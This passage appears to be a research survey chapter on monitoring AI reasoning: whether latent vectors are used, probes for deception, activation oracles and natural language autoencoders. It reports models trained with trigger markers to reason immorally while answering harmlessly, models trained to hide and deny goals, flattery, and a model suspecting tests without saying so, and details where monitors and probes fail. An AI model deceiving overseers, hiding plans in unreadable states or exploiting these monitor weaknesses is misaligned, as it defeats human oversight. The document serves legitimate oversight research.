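### Replacing the vectors

Better scores don't show that a model uses what its vectors contain. In *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested separately whether the vectors depend on the question and whether the answer depends on the vectors.

The vectors were very similar across quite different images and questions, and became more so as the model produced more of them. When the researchers replaced all of Monet's vectors with one fixed vector, accuracy rose by 0.5 percentage points on V* and fell by 1.0 and 0.7 on two other tests. They also wrote 30 new questions about image regions that Monet's vectors were supposed to represent. A model that received only the vectors did worse than one guessing from the question text. Monet got 76.7% right with the original image.

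Li and colleagues then trained a model, CapImagine, to describe in words what each helper image would have shown. It scored 85.9% on V*, compared with 83.3% for Monet. On everyday scenes and charts, CapImagine scored 54.8%, compared with 46.9% for Monet when Li and colleagues ran it. Monet's developers reported 55.5%, which is higher than CapImagine's score.

CapImagine's accuracy on V* fell from 85.9% to 22.5% when another model rewrote its descriptions to support a wrong answer, so the text clearly influenced the answer. However, this test is harsher than the one for Monet, because the fixed vector used there did not support any particular answer.

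In *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) found much the same in four systems, including Monet. For each system and test, at least one kind of meaningless replacement left accuracy within 2 percentage points of normal. They suspected the training data was the cause, because most of its helper images were crops of the original picture, which the model could already see.

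To test this, they trained a model on pictures with the important region hidden, so that only the vectors contained it. The model scored 75% with correct vectors and about 60% with meaningless ones. They also trained a model on puzzles about rotating Tetris-like shapes. It learned to use vectors the researchers made from a picture of the rotation, scoring 86%, but did not learn to produce equally useful vectors itself. With its own vectors it scored only 33%, where guessing would give 25%.

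Deleting vectors can give the wrong impression, as Coconut's arithmetic results showed. *CALR* (2026) studied a system that learned its vectors from images of written reasoning. Deleting the vectors cut accuracy from 43% to 1%, but replacing them with vectors from a different problem left it at 42%. *Beyond Visual Memory* (2026) separates such effects by testing the vectors' contents apart from their format and the markers around them.

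### Why training lets the vectors go unused

Luo, Dugad and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Imagery That Matters*, made the comparison fairer by altering the vectors and the written reasoning in the same ways. They deleted each one, shuffled it or replaced it with material from another problem, then measured how likely the model still was to give its original answer. In Mirage, Monet and two other systems, altering the text usually lowered that likelihood more than altering the vectors did. In Mirage, the difference was clear for deletion and shuffling but small for replacement.

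They trace the problem to the two stages of training. The first rewards vectors for resembling a helper image, which does not require the model to use them. The second rewards correct text, which the model may be able to produce from the original image and its earlier words alone. Once the model ignores its vectors, changing them no longer changes the error, so training cannot improve them.

Luo and colleagues' remedy, AnchorSim, has the model predict each word twice, once with its vectors and once with them hidden, and penalises it when the predictions are too similar. The model could satisfy this rule by letting the vectors change its words in useless ways. It therefore also learns from a slowly updated copy of itself that knows the right answer. Training reduces

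total error = D(copy, model) − λ × D(with vectors, without vectors),

where D measures how different two sets of word probabilities are, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

After this training, altering the vectors changed 29–37% of answers, up from 15–17%, and reduced accuracy by up to 9 percentage points. The average score on nine tests rose to 62.4%, which is 13.5 points above the original model, but the usual training with vectors had already provided 10.8 of those points. *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes another training method that makes answers depend more on the vectors.

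AnchorSim improves performance by moving more of the model's reasoning into vectors that people cannot read, and it does not require those vectors to be decodable. This can make oversight harder. When the model ignores what the vectors contain, they can't carry a hidden plan, and the written reasoning is the better guide to how the model reached its answer.

### Monitoring reasoning about pictures

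Researchers have done little to test whether a monitor can find a harmful plan in a model's drawings. Most faithfulness studies in this area test whether what a model writes matches the image it was given. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) found that a model can attend to the right part of a picture and still describe it wrongly. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) has models name the objects relevant to an answer before giving it, which gives researchers something specific to check.

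A monitor may also need to know whether an answer came from the picture or from misleading text beside it. *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that misleading text consistently influenced models. Short chains of thought often revealed this by openly contradicting the picture. Models trained to reason in several steps wrote longer chains, in which the influence was hard to detect unless the monitor already knew what to look for. This contrasts with Guan and colleagues' finding that longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor, which may not hold for questions about images.

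### What a picture can express

Suppose a model does draw its reasoning and use the drawing. In the cube puzzle, it might draw a transparent cube with E on the left face and F on the right. An overseer can see at once that E and F are opposite each other, and so not adjacent. But the drawing also shows that A is opposite C and B is opposite D, and nothing in it indicates which of these facts the model used.

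A condition is harder to draw. An example is "If F were attached to D instead of C in the net, it would still end up opposite E." The model could draw that other net, but the drawing would look like a claim about a real net unless something marked it as a supposition. A drawing may also fail to show the model's goal. One with D opposite E could be a mistake, a possibility the model is about to reject, or an answer meant to match what the user wants.

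For example, suppose an office robot draws a floor plan with a line from the lift to a locked storeroom, along a corridor with no cameras marked. The corridor may have no cameras, or the robot may have left them out of the drawing. The line could be the route it intends to take, one it has been told to avoid, or one it expects a thief to use.

Some philosophers think pictures alone cannot settle such questions. Ludwig Wittgenstein pointed out that a picture of a boxer in a certain stance could tell someone how to stand, how not to stand, or how a particular man once stood. Jerry Fodor asked how a picture of a tall, fat man could express the thought that he is fat without expressing the thought that he is tall. In the essay "Pictures Can't Say Ain't", Sol Worth argued that pictures cannot deny anything.

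Diagrams can, however, express negation and conditions. In a system invented by the philosopher Charles Peirce, drawing a closed line around something denies it. To tell a robot "if the hall is occupied, go through the kitchen", you draw a closed line around both "hall occupied" and a smaller closed line containing "go through the kitchen". This rules out the hall being occupied without the robot going through the kitchen. Sun-Joo Shin later proved that a system of Venn diagrams can support strict logical proof. Elisabeth Camp has argued that a creature could think in maps, which have parts and rules for combining them but are not sentences.

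Peirce's closed line does not look like denial and means it only by convention. A critic could reasonably call it a word rather than a picture, but an overseer who knows the convention can still read the diagram. A model trained only on whether its answers are right might develop its own conventions, such as a faint line for a route it has rejected, and perhaps nobody would know what they meant.

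Drawings also have an advantage over text, because the robot can't draw a route without showing where it goes. It could write something vague like "I'll go the back way" without mentioning cameras, but if it drew the route on a plan with the cameras marked, anyone could see that the route avoids all of them.

Words such as "I will" and "suppose" help to distinguish a plan from a guess, although a model can use them misleadingly. To tell which one a drawing shows, an overseer has to look at how the system uses it. They could move a door in the robot's drawing. If the robot changes course, it is using the drawing to find its way. They could then block the route to the storeroom. If the robot looks for another way in, the storeroom is probably its goal. If it only revises where it expects the thief to go, the line was probably a prediction.

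## Detecting reasoning from internal activity

Researchers can record a system's internal activity even when it produces nothing an overseer can read or look at. Neuroscientists have used such recordings to work out what brain-injured patients and rats were thinking about, and AI researchers now try something similar with models' hidden states. Decoding means using recorded activity to predict a fact, such as what a patient is imagining, where a rat is, or whether a model relied on a hint.

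As with Coconut's vectors, an accurate decoder shows that the information is present in the activity, but not that the system uses it. Most decoding studies show no more than this. Showing that the system uses the information takes a causal intervention. To show that the system reasons with it is harder still, because researchers must show that the system worked the information out from something else and then drew a further conclusion from it. Anthropic's Dallas experiment comes close, because Claude had to work out "Texas" itself and its answer depended on that step.

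### Imagining tennis on request

In 2006, the neuroscientist Adrian Owen and colleagues scanned a woman diagnosed as being in a vegetative state, in which patients may open their eyes but show no sign of awareness. As *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* describes, they asked her to imagine playing tennis or walking through her house for 30 seconds at a time. Each task activated the same brain areas as it did in healthy volunteers, and the activity stopped when they told her to relax. They concluded that she was aware and had decided to cooperate.

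Giving the patient a command is a stricter test of awareness than playing her sentences and watching which brain areas respond, because a brain can process speech without awareness. To follow a command, she has to understand it, remember it and keep carrying it out, and the researchers decide in advance which brain activity should appear and when.

Greenberg (2007), in *Comment on "Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State"*, argued that even this was not strict enough, because the last word of each command named the thing to imagine and might have triggered the brain activity automatically. One check would be to say "Sharleen was playing tennis", which contains the word but is not an instruction. Another would be to ask the patient to imagine visiting her home after playing tennis. If she understood, the activity should match visiting her home, even though "tennis" came last.

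In a comment, Nachev and Husain (2007) suggested comparing the instructions "imagine playing tennis" and "do not imagine playing tennis". They also doubted that the scan showed a decision, because nobody would have concluded that the patient had refused if her brain had not responded.

Later work partly answered both objections. *Electrophysiological and Neuroimaging Studies*, a review, describes a patient who answered simple questions with the two kinds of imagery. If imagining tennis means yes and imagining the house means no, the same instructions can lead to either kind of activity, so the words alone cannot explain why the activity keeps matching the true answer. Four more of the 54 patients in that study could produce the activity at will.

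The largest study so far, *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024), tested 353 adults with brain injuries at six centres, using functional MRI, EEG (which records electrical activity at the scalp) or both. Of the 241 who did not visibly respond to commands, 60 (25%) showed brain activity indicating that they were following the commands.

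The other 112 patients could follow commands at the bedside, so their results can be used to check how much the scans miss. Only 43 of them (38%) responded on the scans. The researchers had set their tests to avoid false alarms, and the tasks probably require more memory and attention than squeezing a hand. A positive scan is therefore good evidence that a patient is following commands, but a negative scan is only weak evidence that the patient is not. The 25% figure is also not a reliable estimate for all such patients, because the centres did not recruit at random and their rates ranged from 2% to 45%.

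Greenberg's objection is even more serious for language models. A model that reads "do not imagine playing tennis" has to process the word "tennis", so its hidden states will probably contain information about tennis whatever it does next. Similarly, a decoder that finds information about deception in a model's hidden states may only be detecting that the prompt mentions deception.

### Rats that steered by remembered places

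In *Volitional activation of remote place representations with a hippocampal brain-machine interface*, Lai, Tanaka and colleagues (2023) rewarded rats for producing specific brain activity, because rats can't be asked to imagine something. They recorded from the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, where each "place cell" fires mainly when the animal is in a particular place.

A rat ran on a treadmill through a virtual arena for about 40 minutes, collecting rewards at one goal after another, while researchers recorded its brain activity. They used the recordings to train a neural network to predict the rat's location from its brain activity. They then disconnected the treadmill, so the rat could move through the arena only by producing activity that the network decoded as another location.

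Three of the four rats managed it. They took 15.1 seconds on average to reach a goal, compared with 6.9 seconds when running, and some of the extra time came from decoding delays. The rats stayed still in 10 of 161 trials and reached the goal in all 10. In another task, they stayed at the centre of the arena and moved an object to the goal by activating their neural representation of the goal's location and keeping it active for several seconds.

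A rat might have succeeded just by becoming more excited, which could make all its cells fire faster. To test this, the researchers shuffled the recordings among the cells and ran them through the decoder again, and the simulated journeys took much longer. Journeys also took much longer when they kept the rats' actual paths but swapped the goals, so the rats were not just wandering through remembered places until they reached the right one by chance.

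This design has two strengths that are hard to reproduce with AI models. The researchers knew where each rat was while they trained the decoder, so they were sure of the labels. And because the rat had to produce the activity to get its reward, they could show that it controlled the activity, which they could not have done by passively recording it. In *Closed-loop modulation of remote hippocampal representations with neurofeedback*, rats learned to produce activity representing places the experimenters had chosen, even without a cue showing them the place.

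However, recalling a place moved the rats only because the researchers had built a machine that turned the recall into movement. The experiment shows that a rat can recall a distant place on purpose, but not that a rat choosing its own route compares such places before it sets off.

### How researchers train a probe

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's hidden states. Researchers collect cases with and without the property, record the hidden states in each, and train the probe to distinguish the two groups. They then test it on new cases.

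The simplest probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Here h is the hidden state, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Real hidden states have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but suppose one has only three, (2, −1, 0.5), and training produced the weights (1.5, 1, −2) and the constant 0.2. The total is 3 − 1 − 1 + 0.2 = 1.2, which gives a probability of about 77%.

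Researchers often grade probes by AUROC, which is the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen case with the property it is meant to detect a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

The probe learns whatever separates the two groups of cases, so everything depends on the labels. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, discuss the usual ways of getting labels for deception and find problems with all of them:

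| Source of the label | Example | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or a scenario | The prompt casts the model as an agent with a secret | The model may think it is writing fiction |
| A change in behaviour | The model gives a wrong answer under pressure but a right one without it | The pressure may have changed what the model believes |
| The chain of thought | The model writes that it will lie | Lies the model plans without words count as honest |
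| Special training | Researchers train the model to lie when it sees a certain phrase | The model may have learned a reflex |

Even with perfect labels, a probe may find a pattern that the model does not use. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in research on AI misbehaviour, tested published deception probes on honest texts that resembled deceptive ones. The probes often raised false alarms, for example when a model was being sarcastic or reciting something false. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports cases where success at detecting deception in a model's hidden states did not match success at controlling it.

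### Written and vector reasoning compared

A probe does not need the reasoning to be in words, so it might make up for a missing chain of thought. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) tested this in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* by training four versions of a small model, Llama 3.2 1B. One answered immediately, one wrote out its steps, and two reasoned in vectors, using the CODI and SIM-CoT methods. The models answered school mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions about everyday life.

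The labels came from a hint test, in which the user suggested an answer with a remark such as "I think the answer is 1020". The monitors had to detect when this remark had changed the model's answer to the one suggested.

Unusually, the hints were always correct. If they had been wrong, a monitor could have done well just by checking whether the model's answer matched the hint, because the models would rarely have reached the same wrong answer on their own. With correct hints, the monitor had to distinguish a model that solved the problem from one that copied the answer.

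At first, the models did not reliably copy the answers they were given. When Ferreira and colleagues gave the CODI model the right answer as a hint, its accuracy in mathematics fell from 55.5% to 30.7%. The researchers therefore trained all the models further to exploit hints, which raised accuracy with a hint above 90% and hardly changed it without one. During this training, they saved versions that relied on hints to different degrees, and they averaged the monitors' scores over them.

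They trained one probe for each version on the hidden states at the answer, and tested it on similar questions and on a new set of each type. The average AUROC scores were roughly:

| How the model reasons | Mathematics | New mathematics | Everyday questions | New everyday questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Written steps | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
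| Vectors (CODI) | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Vectors (SIM-CoT) | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

In mathematics, the probes did about as well on vectors as on written steps, and their scores fell only slightly on new problems. On new everyday questions, their scores fell sharply for both vector models, to near chance for SIM-CoT. An overseer who tested the probes only on familiar questions would not have expected this drop.

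Ferreira and colleagues also trained language models to detect from text alone when a model had relied on a hint. In mathematics, such a monitor scored 0.92 when given written steps and about 0.81 when given only the vector models' answers. The written steps helped because they contradicted the answer in 79% of cases where the model had relied on the hint and 4% of the others. In one case, the model calculated 16 ÷ 20 × 100 = 80 and then answered 60.

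On everyday questions, the model could usually write something that supported the hinted answer, and contradictions appeared in only 26% of cases where it had relied on the hint. The text monitor scored 0.68 on these questions. When the researchers created contradictions by replacing the reasoning in the hint-reliant cases with reasoning about other questions, the score rose to 0.82. In mathematics, giving the monitor words decoded from the vectors closed the gap with written steps, but it did not help with everyday questions.

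Ferreira and colleagues conclude that monitorability depended more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the reasoning was in words. Their results fit this conclusion, but the high probe scores are not evidence that the probe decoded the reasoning. The probe did just as well on the model that answered at once, which had no intermediate steps to decode, and it relied mostly on the answer token. By that point, the model's hidden states apparently differ depending on whether it copied the answer.

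When the researchers restricted the monitors to the reasoning itself, reading text mostly worked better than probes for the model that wrote out its steps, while probes worked better for the vector models in mathematics. Scores were generally lower on everyday questions. The models may not need their vectors for these questions, since earlier studies found that removing the vectors does not reduce accuracy on them.

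### Misbehaviour trained into the vectors

In *Ulterior Motives*, Ramjee (2026) asked whether a probe could detect harmful reasoning in a model's vectors while its answers looked harmless. Ramjee started with 12,000 short stories about social situations, each with a moral and an immoral action. For each story, the language model GPT-4o wrote five steps of moral reasoning and five of immoral reasoning. Ramjee then trained GPT-2 on this material to reason in vectors, using the Coconut method.

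Ramjee added two special markers to some of the prompts. An "arming" marker went with immoral reasoning, and a "release" marker allowed the model to act on it. Six vectors preceded each answer in the tests:

| Markers in the prompt | Reasoning the model learned | Moral answers in tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | Moral | 94.2% |
| Arming only | Immoral | 91.7% |
| Release only | Moral | 93.8% |
| Both | Immoral | 12.4% |

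The important case is the model given only the arming marker. Its answers look almost the same as usual, but adding the release marker makes most of its answers immoral.

Ramjee trained a separate probe on each of the six vectors to distinguish prompts with both markers from prompts with only the release marker. Ramjee then tested whether the probes could distinguish prompts with only the arming marker from prompts with neither, which the model answered in nearly the same way. The probe for the first vector was right 89.4% of the time. Accuracy fell with each later vector, to 58.3% for the sixth, compared with 50% for guessing.

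Ramjee's explanation is that the model plans something immoral in its early vectors and then suppresses the plan as it prepares a harmless answer. If so, overseers should monitor the early vectors most closely.

A simpler explanation is that the probe could succeed by detecting a trace of the arming marker, which appeared in only one of the two groups of prompts in both training and testing. Such a trace might well be strongest just after the prompt and then fade. The release marker does not rule this out, because a model that simply remembered seeing the arming marker could also give immoral answers when it saw both markers.

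The vectors may still hold immoral reasoning, since they replaced written steps of immoral reasoning during training. Researchers could test this by training the model with another marker that has no effect on its reasoning and checking whether the probes react to that marker too. They could also remove or swap the vectors, as Aswal and colleagues did with Coconut's logic puzzles. If the model still gave immoral answers when both markers were present and the vectors had been removed or swapped, its decision would not depend on the vectors.

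### From trained misbehaviour to the real thing

Ramjee trained the misbehaviour into the model in order to know which cases were bad. The worry is that a model might develop a plan that nobody trained into it, and a probe that detects trained-in misbehaviour may not detect such a plan.

Smith and colleagues compare deception in AI models with deception in animals. A dog may whine at the door as if it needs the toilet, then run out to play. It may want its owner to believe something false, or it may have learned only that whining opens the door. One way to distinguish these is to see whether the dog gives up when its owner is clearly sceptical. A model that misbehaves whenever it sees a marker is probably closer to the dog that has learned a habit. We have no strong reason to think that its hidden states resemble those of a model that works out what its overseers believe and how to mislead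 them.

The labels in other tests are doubtful for similar reasons. Smith and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a scenario from a popular honesty test in which it had to guard a secret facility. It said something false, but its answer included stage directions about its own rigid posture, so it may have been playing a role rather than lying. In another case, a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, Alibaba's model, and it was very hard to convince it otherwise. Gemini may have believed it was Qwen, in which case labelling that claim a lie would train a probe to detect the wrong thing.

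Smith and colleagues argue that without confirmed examples of real deception, nobody can check whether probes trained on such cases will detect it. They do not claim that the probes will fail.

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) avoid the question of intent by training probes to detect statements that the model believes are false. They assembled 163,016 conversations in which a false statement usually contradicts something earlier in the text. Each model learns to arrange information in its hidden states differently, so researchers need to train a new probe for each one. They can use the same conversations each time because the labels do not depend on the model being tested.

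The researchers tested these probes on agents instructed to pursue a hidden side task. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the later steps than a separate language model that saw the agent's actions but not its reasoning. The result therefore does not show that probes beat monitors that read the chain of thought.

They also tested eight models that they or other researchers had trained to have a hidden goal and deny it. The probes had to distinguish these lies from truthful denials by models without the goal. The probes scored at least 0.90 on five models, but their lowest score was 0.63. A monitor that saw only the text could not have told the lies from the truthful denials, because models with and without the goal can give the same denial.

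This improves on the result in *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), which found that detectors based on internal activity worked well when a prompt told models to lie, but did much worse on models trained to lie. Seven of the eight models came from that study. However, Hollinsworth and colleagues did about as well without a probe by asking the model whether it had answered truthfully and comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

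One of the eight models tried to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company but behaved normally with customers on a free plan. The probe detected 94% of its false denials to business customers but only 2% of those to free customers. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not have believed it had the goal when talking to free customers. A probe used in safety tests could therefore miss a goal that becomes active only later, in different circumstances.

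Deception probes have had their best results on models whose statements conflict with their own beliefs. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) points out that a model would have no such conflict to detect if it sincerely believed a harmful action was right.

The way researchers train a test model can also affect what they find inside it. According to *How to train your model organism* (2026), Szablewski and colleagues found this effect strong and unpredictable. Further training can also make probes already in use unreliable. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites work in which rewarding deception made probes less accurate, and other work in which a change of writing style alone reduced the accuracy of one model's probes to chance. The information may still be in the hidden states after such a change, but the old probe no longer detects it. A developer would have to retrain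 the probe after each model update, which again requires cases with known labels.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose that a probe has none of these problems. It detects 90% of misconduct, raises false alarms in 1% of innocent cases, and runs on a system where one case in 1,000 is bad. In 100,000 cases, we would expect:

| | Misconduct | No misconduct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
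| No alarm | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms are real, or about 8%. The general formula is

share of alarms that are real = d × r ÷ (d × r + f × (1 − r)),

where d is the detection rate, f is the false-alarm rate and r is how common misconduct is.

Detecting every case of misconduct would raise the share of alarms that are real only to about 9%, while cutting false alarms to one in 1,000 harmless cases would raise it to 47%. AUROC can hide this difference because it averages over every alarm threshold, and most thresholds would produce too many false alarms to be usable.

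Long tasks make the problem worse. If an honest agent takes 100 steps and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, there is a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. Hollinsworth and colleagues warn that false alarms may be a challenge in real use. They also set their 1% threshold on the same runs they used to test the probes, so the rate on new work could be higher.

An 8% chance of misconduct is still about 80 times the original one in 1,000. Shutting down an agent on that basis would be reckless, but a closer look makes sense. An overseer could run a low-compute probe on everything and send the 1,089 flagged cases to a slower check. If that check had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the probe's, it would leave 81 real alarms and about 10 false ones. A second probe trained on the same labels would probably not be independent, since sarcasm that caused an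 error in one could easily cause the same error in the other.

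## Translating internal states into words

Researchers need labelled cases to train a probe, and its output is a number that addresses only one question. A verbalizer is a method or model that turns hidden states into text. An overseer could use one to discover something they had not thought to test for, which would be especially useful when a model reasons in vectors.

When Claude answers the question about Dallas, some of its internal activity represents Texas. A good translation of that activity should mention Texas, but it should not add that Texas borders Mexico merely because the translator knows this. A reader should also be able to use the translation to predict Claude's behaviour, for example that it will answer "Sacramento" if researchers replace the activity for Texas with activity for California.

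### The logit lens

The simplest verbalizer is the logit lens, which researchers used to find intermediate results in Coconut's vectors. It needs no training, because it takes the weights that the model uses to choose a token, W, and applies them to any hidden state, h:

probabilities = softmax(W × h)

Suppose h is (2, 1) and the vocabulary has only three tokens, with weights of (1, 1) for "Texas", (1, 0) for "Austin" and (0, 1) for "the". The scores are 3, 2 and 1, which softmax turns into 67%, 24% and 9%. The lens would list "Texas" first.

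The logit lens can hardly produce a made-up explanation, because it only ranks single tokens. But the model learned the output matrix W for predicting the next token, so the lens may show what is likely to come next instead of what the state represents. *LatentLens* (2026) gives an example from an image of printed text. At one position, the logit lens returned "potato", while a method that finds words with similar hidden states returned "couch".

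Researchers can test whether the lens misses anything important by reducing a state to what the lens shows and checking whether the model still works. Engels and colleagues limited DiffusionGemma's vectors to tokens with a probability above 3%, which did no harm. Keeping only the eight most likely tokens at each position did no harm either, but many of the eight were hard to interpret, because once one token has nearly all the probability, the other seven are fairly arbitrary. The lens suits DiffusionGemma unusually well because the model builds these vectors out of its token vectors.

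### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that researchers have trained to answer questions about hidden states. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made one from a copy of the target model, which is the model whose states they wanted to read. It works like this:

1. The target model reads some text, and software records its hidden states at chosen tokens.
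2. The oracle receives a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", with a placeholder for each recorded state.
3. After the oracle's second layer, software adds the recorded states to the placeholders' own hidden states.
4. The oracle writes its answer.

In step 3, a placeholder's hidden state becomes

h + |h| × (v ÷ |v|),

where h is its own state, v is the recorded one and the bars mean length. This gives every recorded state the same strength relative to the oracle's own.

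The oracle trained on about a million examples. In some, it answered questions about the target's instructions or yes-or-no questions with known answers. In others, it predicted up to 20 tokens just before or after those whose internal states were recorded, which needs no labelling.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on 20 models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time. The best earlier method that read hidden states, which used the logit lens, named it 4% of the time. On models that secretly followed a coded instruction, the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for a method based on the logit lens.

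An oracle that is right only a fifth of the time still rarely says that it is unsure. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) partially remedied this by having an oracle guess each secret word ten times and keeping a guess only if at least eight agreed. This raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but left an answer for only 19.4% of the cases. Agreement would help less on a question where the oracle has a strong bias, because it could make the same mistake every time.

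Oracles can also detect more than their answers show. In one test of whether a model was flattering its user, an oracle kept answering "No" and was right half the time, no better than chance. But it usually gave "Yes" a higher probability when the model was flattering the user than when it wasn't, with an AUROC of 0.83.

### Natural language autoencoders

A question can itself suggest an answer. If an overseer asks whether a model thinks its user is Russian, an oracle may say yes because that sounds plausible. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by asking nothing. They train two models made from the target, one to describe a hidden state and the other to rebuild the state from the description:

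1. Software takes a hidden state from a middle or late layer of the target.
2. The describing model receives the state in place of a word and writes four or five short passages about it.
3. The rebuilding model reads only those passages and produces a vector.
4. Training adjusts the rebuilding model to bring its vector closer to the original state, and rewards the describing model for text that made this possible.

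The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

score = 1 − (error of the rebuilt states ÷ error from always guessing the average state)

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and rebuilding from text gives an error of 0.15, the score is 0.70. Autoencoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective doesn't require readable English, and in early experiments some descriptions turned into garbled text while the score kept rising. The researchers therefore start by training both models on summaries that Claude wrote of what a model reading a passage might be "thinking about", and later penalise descriptions that drift too far from this style. To check whether the descriptions carried information in a private code, they paraphrased them, changed the order of the passages and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so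 most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The method has revealed information that models did not write down. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions suggested that it had assumed the user was a Russian speaker well before it replied. The researchers then found faulty training data that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. In another study, they looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. On 10 of 16 tests, the descriptions indicated this suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts. On seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

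The researchers also tried to change a model's output by editing a description of its internal state. When Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the description of its state at the end of the first line indicated that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions into vectors and added the difference to the model's state. The model then switched to "mouse" or "house" about half the time, though some of the resulting lines were odd. This is better evidence than a plausible description alone, because editing the description often changed the output in the expected way.

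Individual details in these descriptions are much less reliable. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the autoencoders' descriptions contradicted the text the target model had read or had no support in it. In one example, the text gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, while the description gives Kristopher Ellis and Tracy Ellzell.

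A claim in a description that the text doesn't support is not always a mistake, because a hidden state can contain the model's own inferences. Invented names are mistakes, but descriptions that contain them are still useful. The description of the singer was right that the text was giving someone's real name, though it had the wrong name. A separate language model that saw only a description could pick the actual next passage from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

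Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read descriptions for their themes and trust a claim more if it recurs at neighbouring tokens. They found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Lek and colleagues retrained autoencoders on three open models and found that the rate rose as the autoencoders rebuilt the states more accurately. Their alternative method, Flow-NLA, slowed this rise while keeping most of the gains in usefulness.

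### The translator's own knowledge

Every oracle and autoencoder is also a language model that knows a great deal about the world. Suppose such a translator reads a hidden state from the question about Dallas and writes "Texas". The target may have worked out Texas, or the hidden state may have contained only "Dallas" and the translator added "Texas" from its own knowledge. An overseer would learn about the target's reasoning only in the first case.

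In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this with verbalizers that included an earlier, more narrowly trained kind of oracle. They used questions from previous studies, such as which currency a country uses. With Llama 3 as both target and translator, the oracle got an average of 64% right, the same score Llama 3 got from the original text without any hidden states. With Ministral, the oracle got 61% right, compared with 68% from the text alone. High scores on these questions therefore don't show that a verbalizer has extracted anything from the hidden states except the topic.

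Li and colleagues then trained the target on biographies of made-up people, which the translator had never seen. These are the results for questions about each person's country:

| Facts the target had learned | Translator given only the text | Oracle given hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Countries that suit the names | 36% | 72% |
| The same countries, shuffled among the people | 2% | 3% |
| Invented countries | 0% | 0% |

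The oracle seemed to do well when it could guess a country from a name, but failed when only the target's knowledge would have helped. The researchers also reversed the experiment, teaching the made-up facts to the oracle instead of the target. The oracle named the right favourite food 45% of the time, even though the target knew nothing about these people. Some of those answers could be lucky guesses, since there were at most ten foods to choose from.

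Broader training helps somewhat. In a similar test with shuffled facts, Karvonen and colleagues' oracles for open models named the right fact about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for a model without oracle training. Their oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The oracles had not been trained on these facts, so they must have recovered some of them from the hidden states. But the open target models could state the facts more than 80% of the time when asked directly, so their oracles missed most of the facts the targets could state.

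These studies and others suggest several controls:

| What researchers do | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|
| Give the translator the original text but no hidden state | It does just as well |
| Compare the rebuilt state with states from unrelated texts | It matches them almost as closely |
| Give the reader a description of a slightly different text | The reader's answers hardly change |
| Teach the target facts that the translator does not know | The translator cannot report them |
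| Make one claim in a description false and rebuild the state | The false version fits as well as the true one |

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) uses unrelated states to find the score expected by chance, and judges each claim separately. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether descriptions reveal the native language of people who wrote essays in English. The researchers also ask the target model directly, in 32 ways, to see whether it would name the language without the descriptions.

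Lek and colleagues used pairs of near-identical texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". Like the reversible sentences in the aphasia tests, the texts in each pair share almost all their words but differ in who did what. After a few hundred rounds of training, the right description typically made the correct answer 3 to 11 times as likely as the description of the other text did, compared with 2 to 3 times before training. So the descriptions gain specific information, even as they also gain errors.

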